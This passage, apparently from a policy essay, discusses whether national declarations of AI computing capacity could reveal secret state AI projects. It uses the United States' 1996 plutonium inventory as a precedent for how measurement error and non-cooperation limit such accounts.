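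Nuclear weapons programmes offer a precedent. In 1996 the United States published an account of all the plutonium it had made or acquired since 1944, including plutonium for weapons. Of the 111.4 tonnes in total, about 2.8 tonnes were listed as "inventory differences", the gap between the amount recorded and the amount officials could measure. That would have been enough for more than 400 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kilograms. The government attributed the gap mostly to poor measurements and record-keeping in the early decades.

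Declaring computing capacity would not reveal a model's weights, just as publishing those totals did not reveal how to build a bomb. But the plutonium account also shows how much ordinary measurement error can hide. In the computing example, a 5% error in the national total would equal the entire unexplained remainder. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be 1% of the total, so the accounts could expose it only if their error were smaller than 1%. Outside estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone could be about a quarter too high or too low. A register of chip serial numbers, checked against manufacturers' sales and data centres' electricity use, would be much more accurate, though adding older chips would take years.

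Defence ministries could limit what they reveal by declaring one total with no locations. A rival would still notice if that total tripled in a year, and some governments would refuse for that reason. China has another reason to refuse, because an honest count would include any chips its companies had obtained in breach of American export controls. Cloud companies would object to publishing how they divide their capacity, and national totals would hide each company's figures only in countries with several large providers.

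Even perfect accounts would show only how much computing each broad use received, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the work is. An army could run a finished commercial model for its target planners on a few thousand chips, about 0.03% of the capacity in the example, and declare them all correctly. The accounts would be far more useful for detecting a state that was training its own frontier model, because training takes too many chips to fall within a good register's margin of error.
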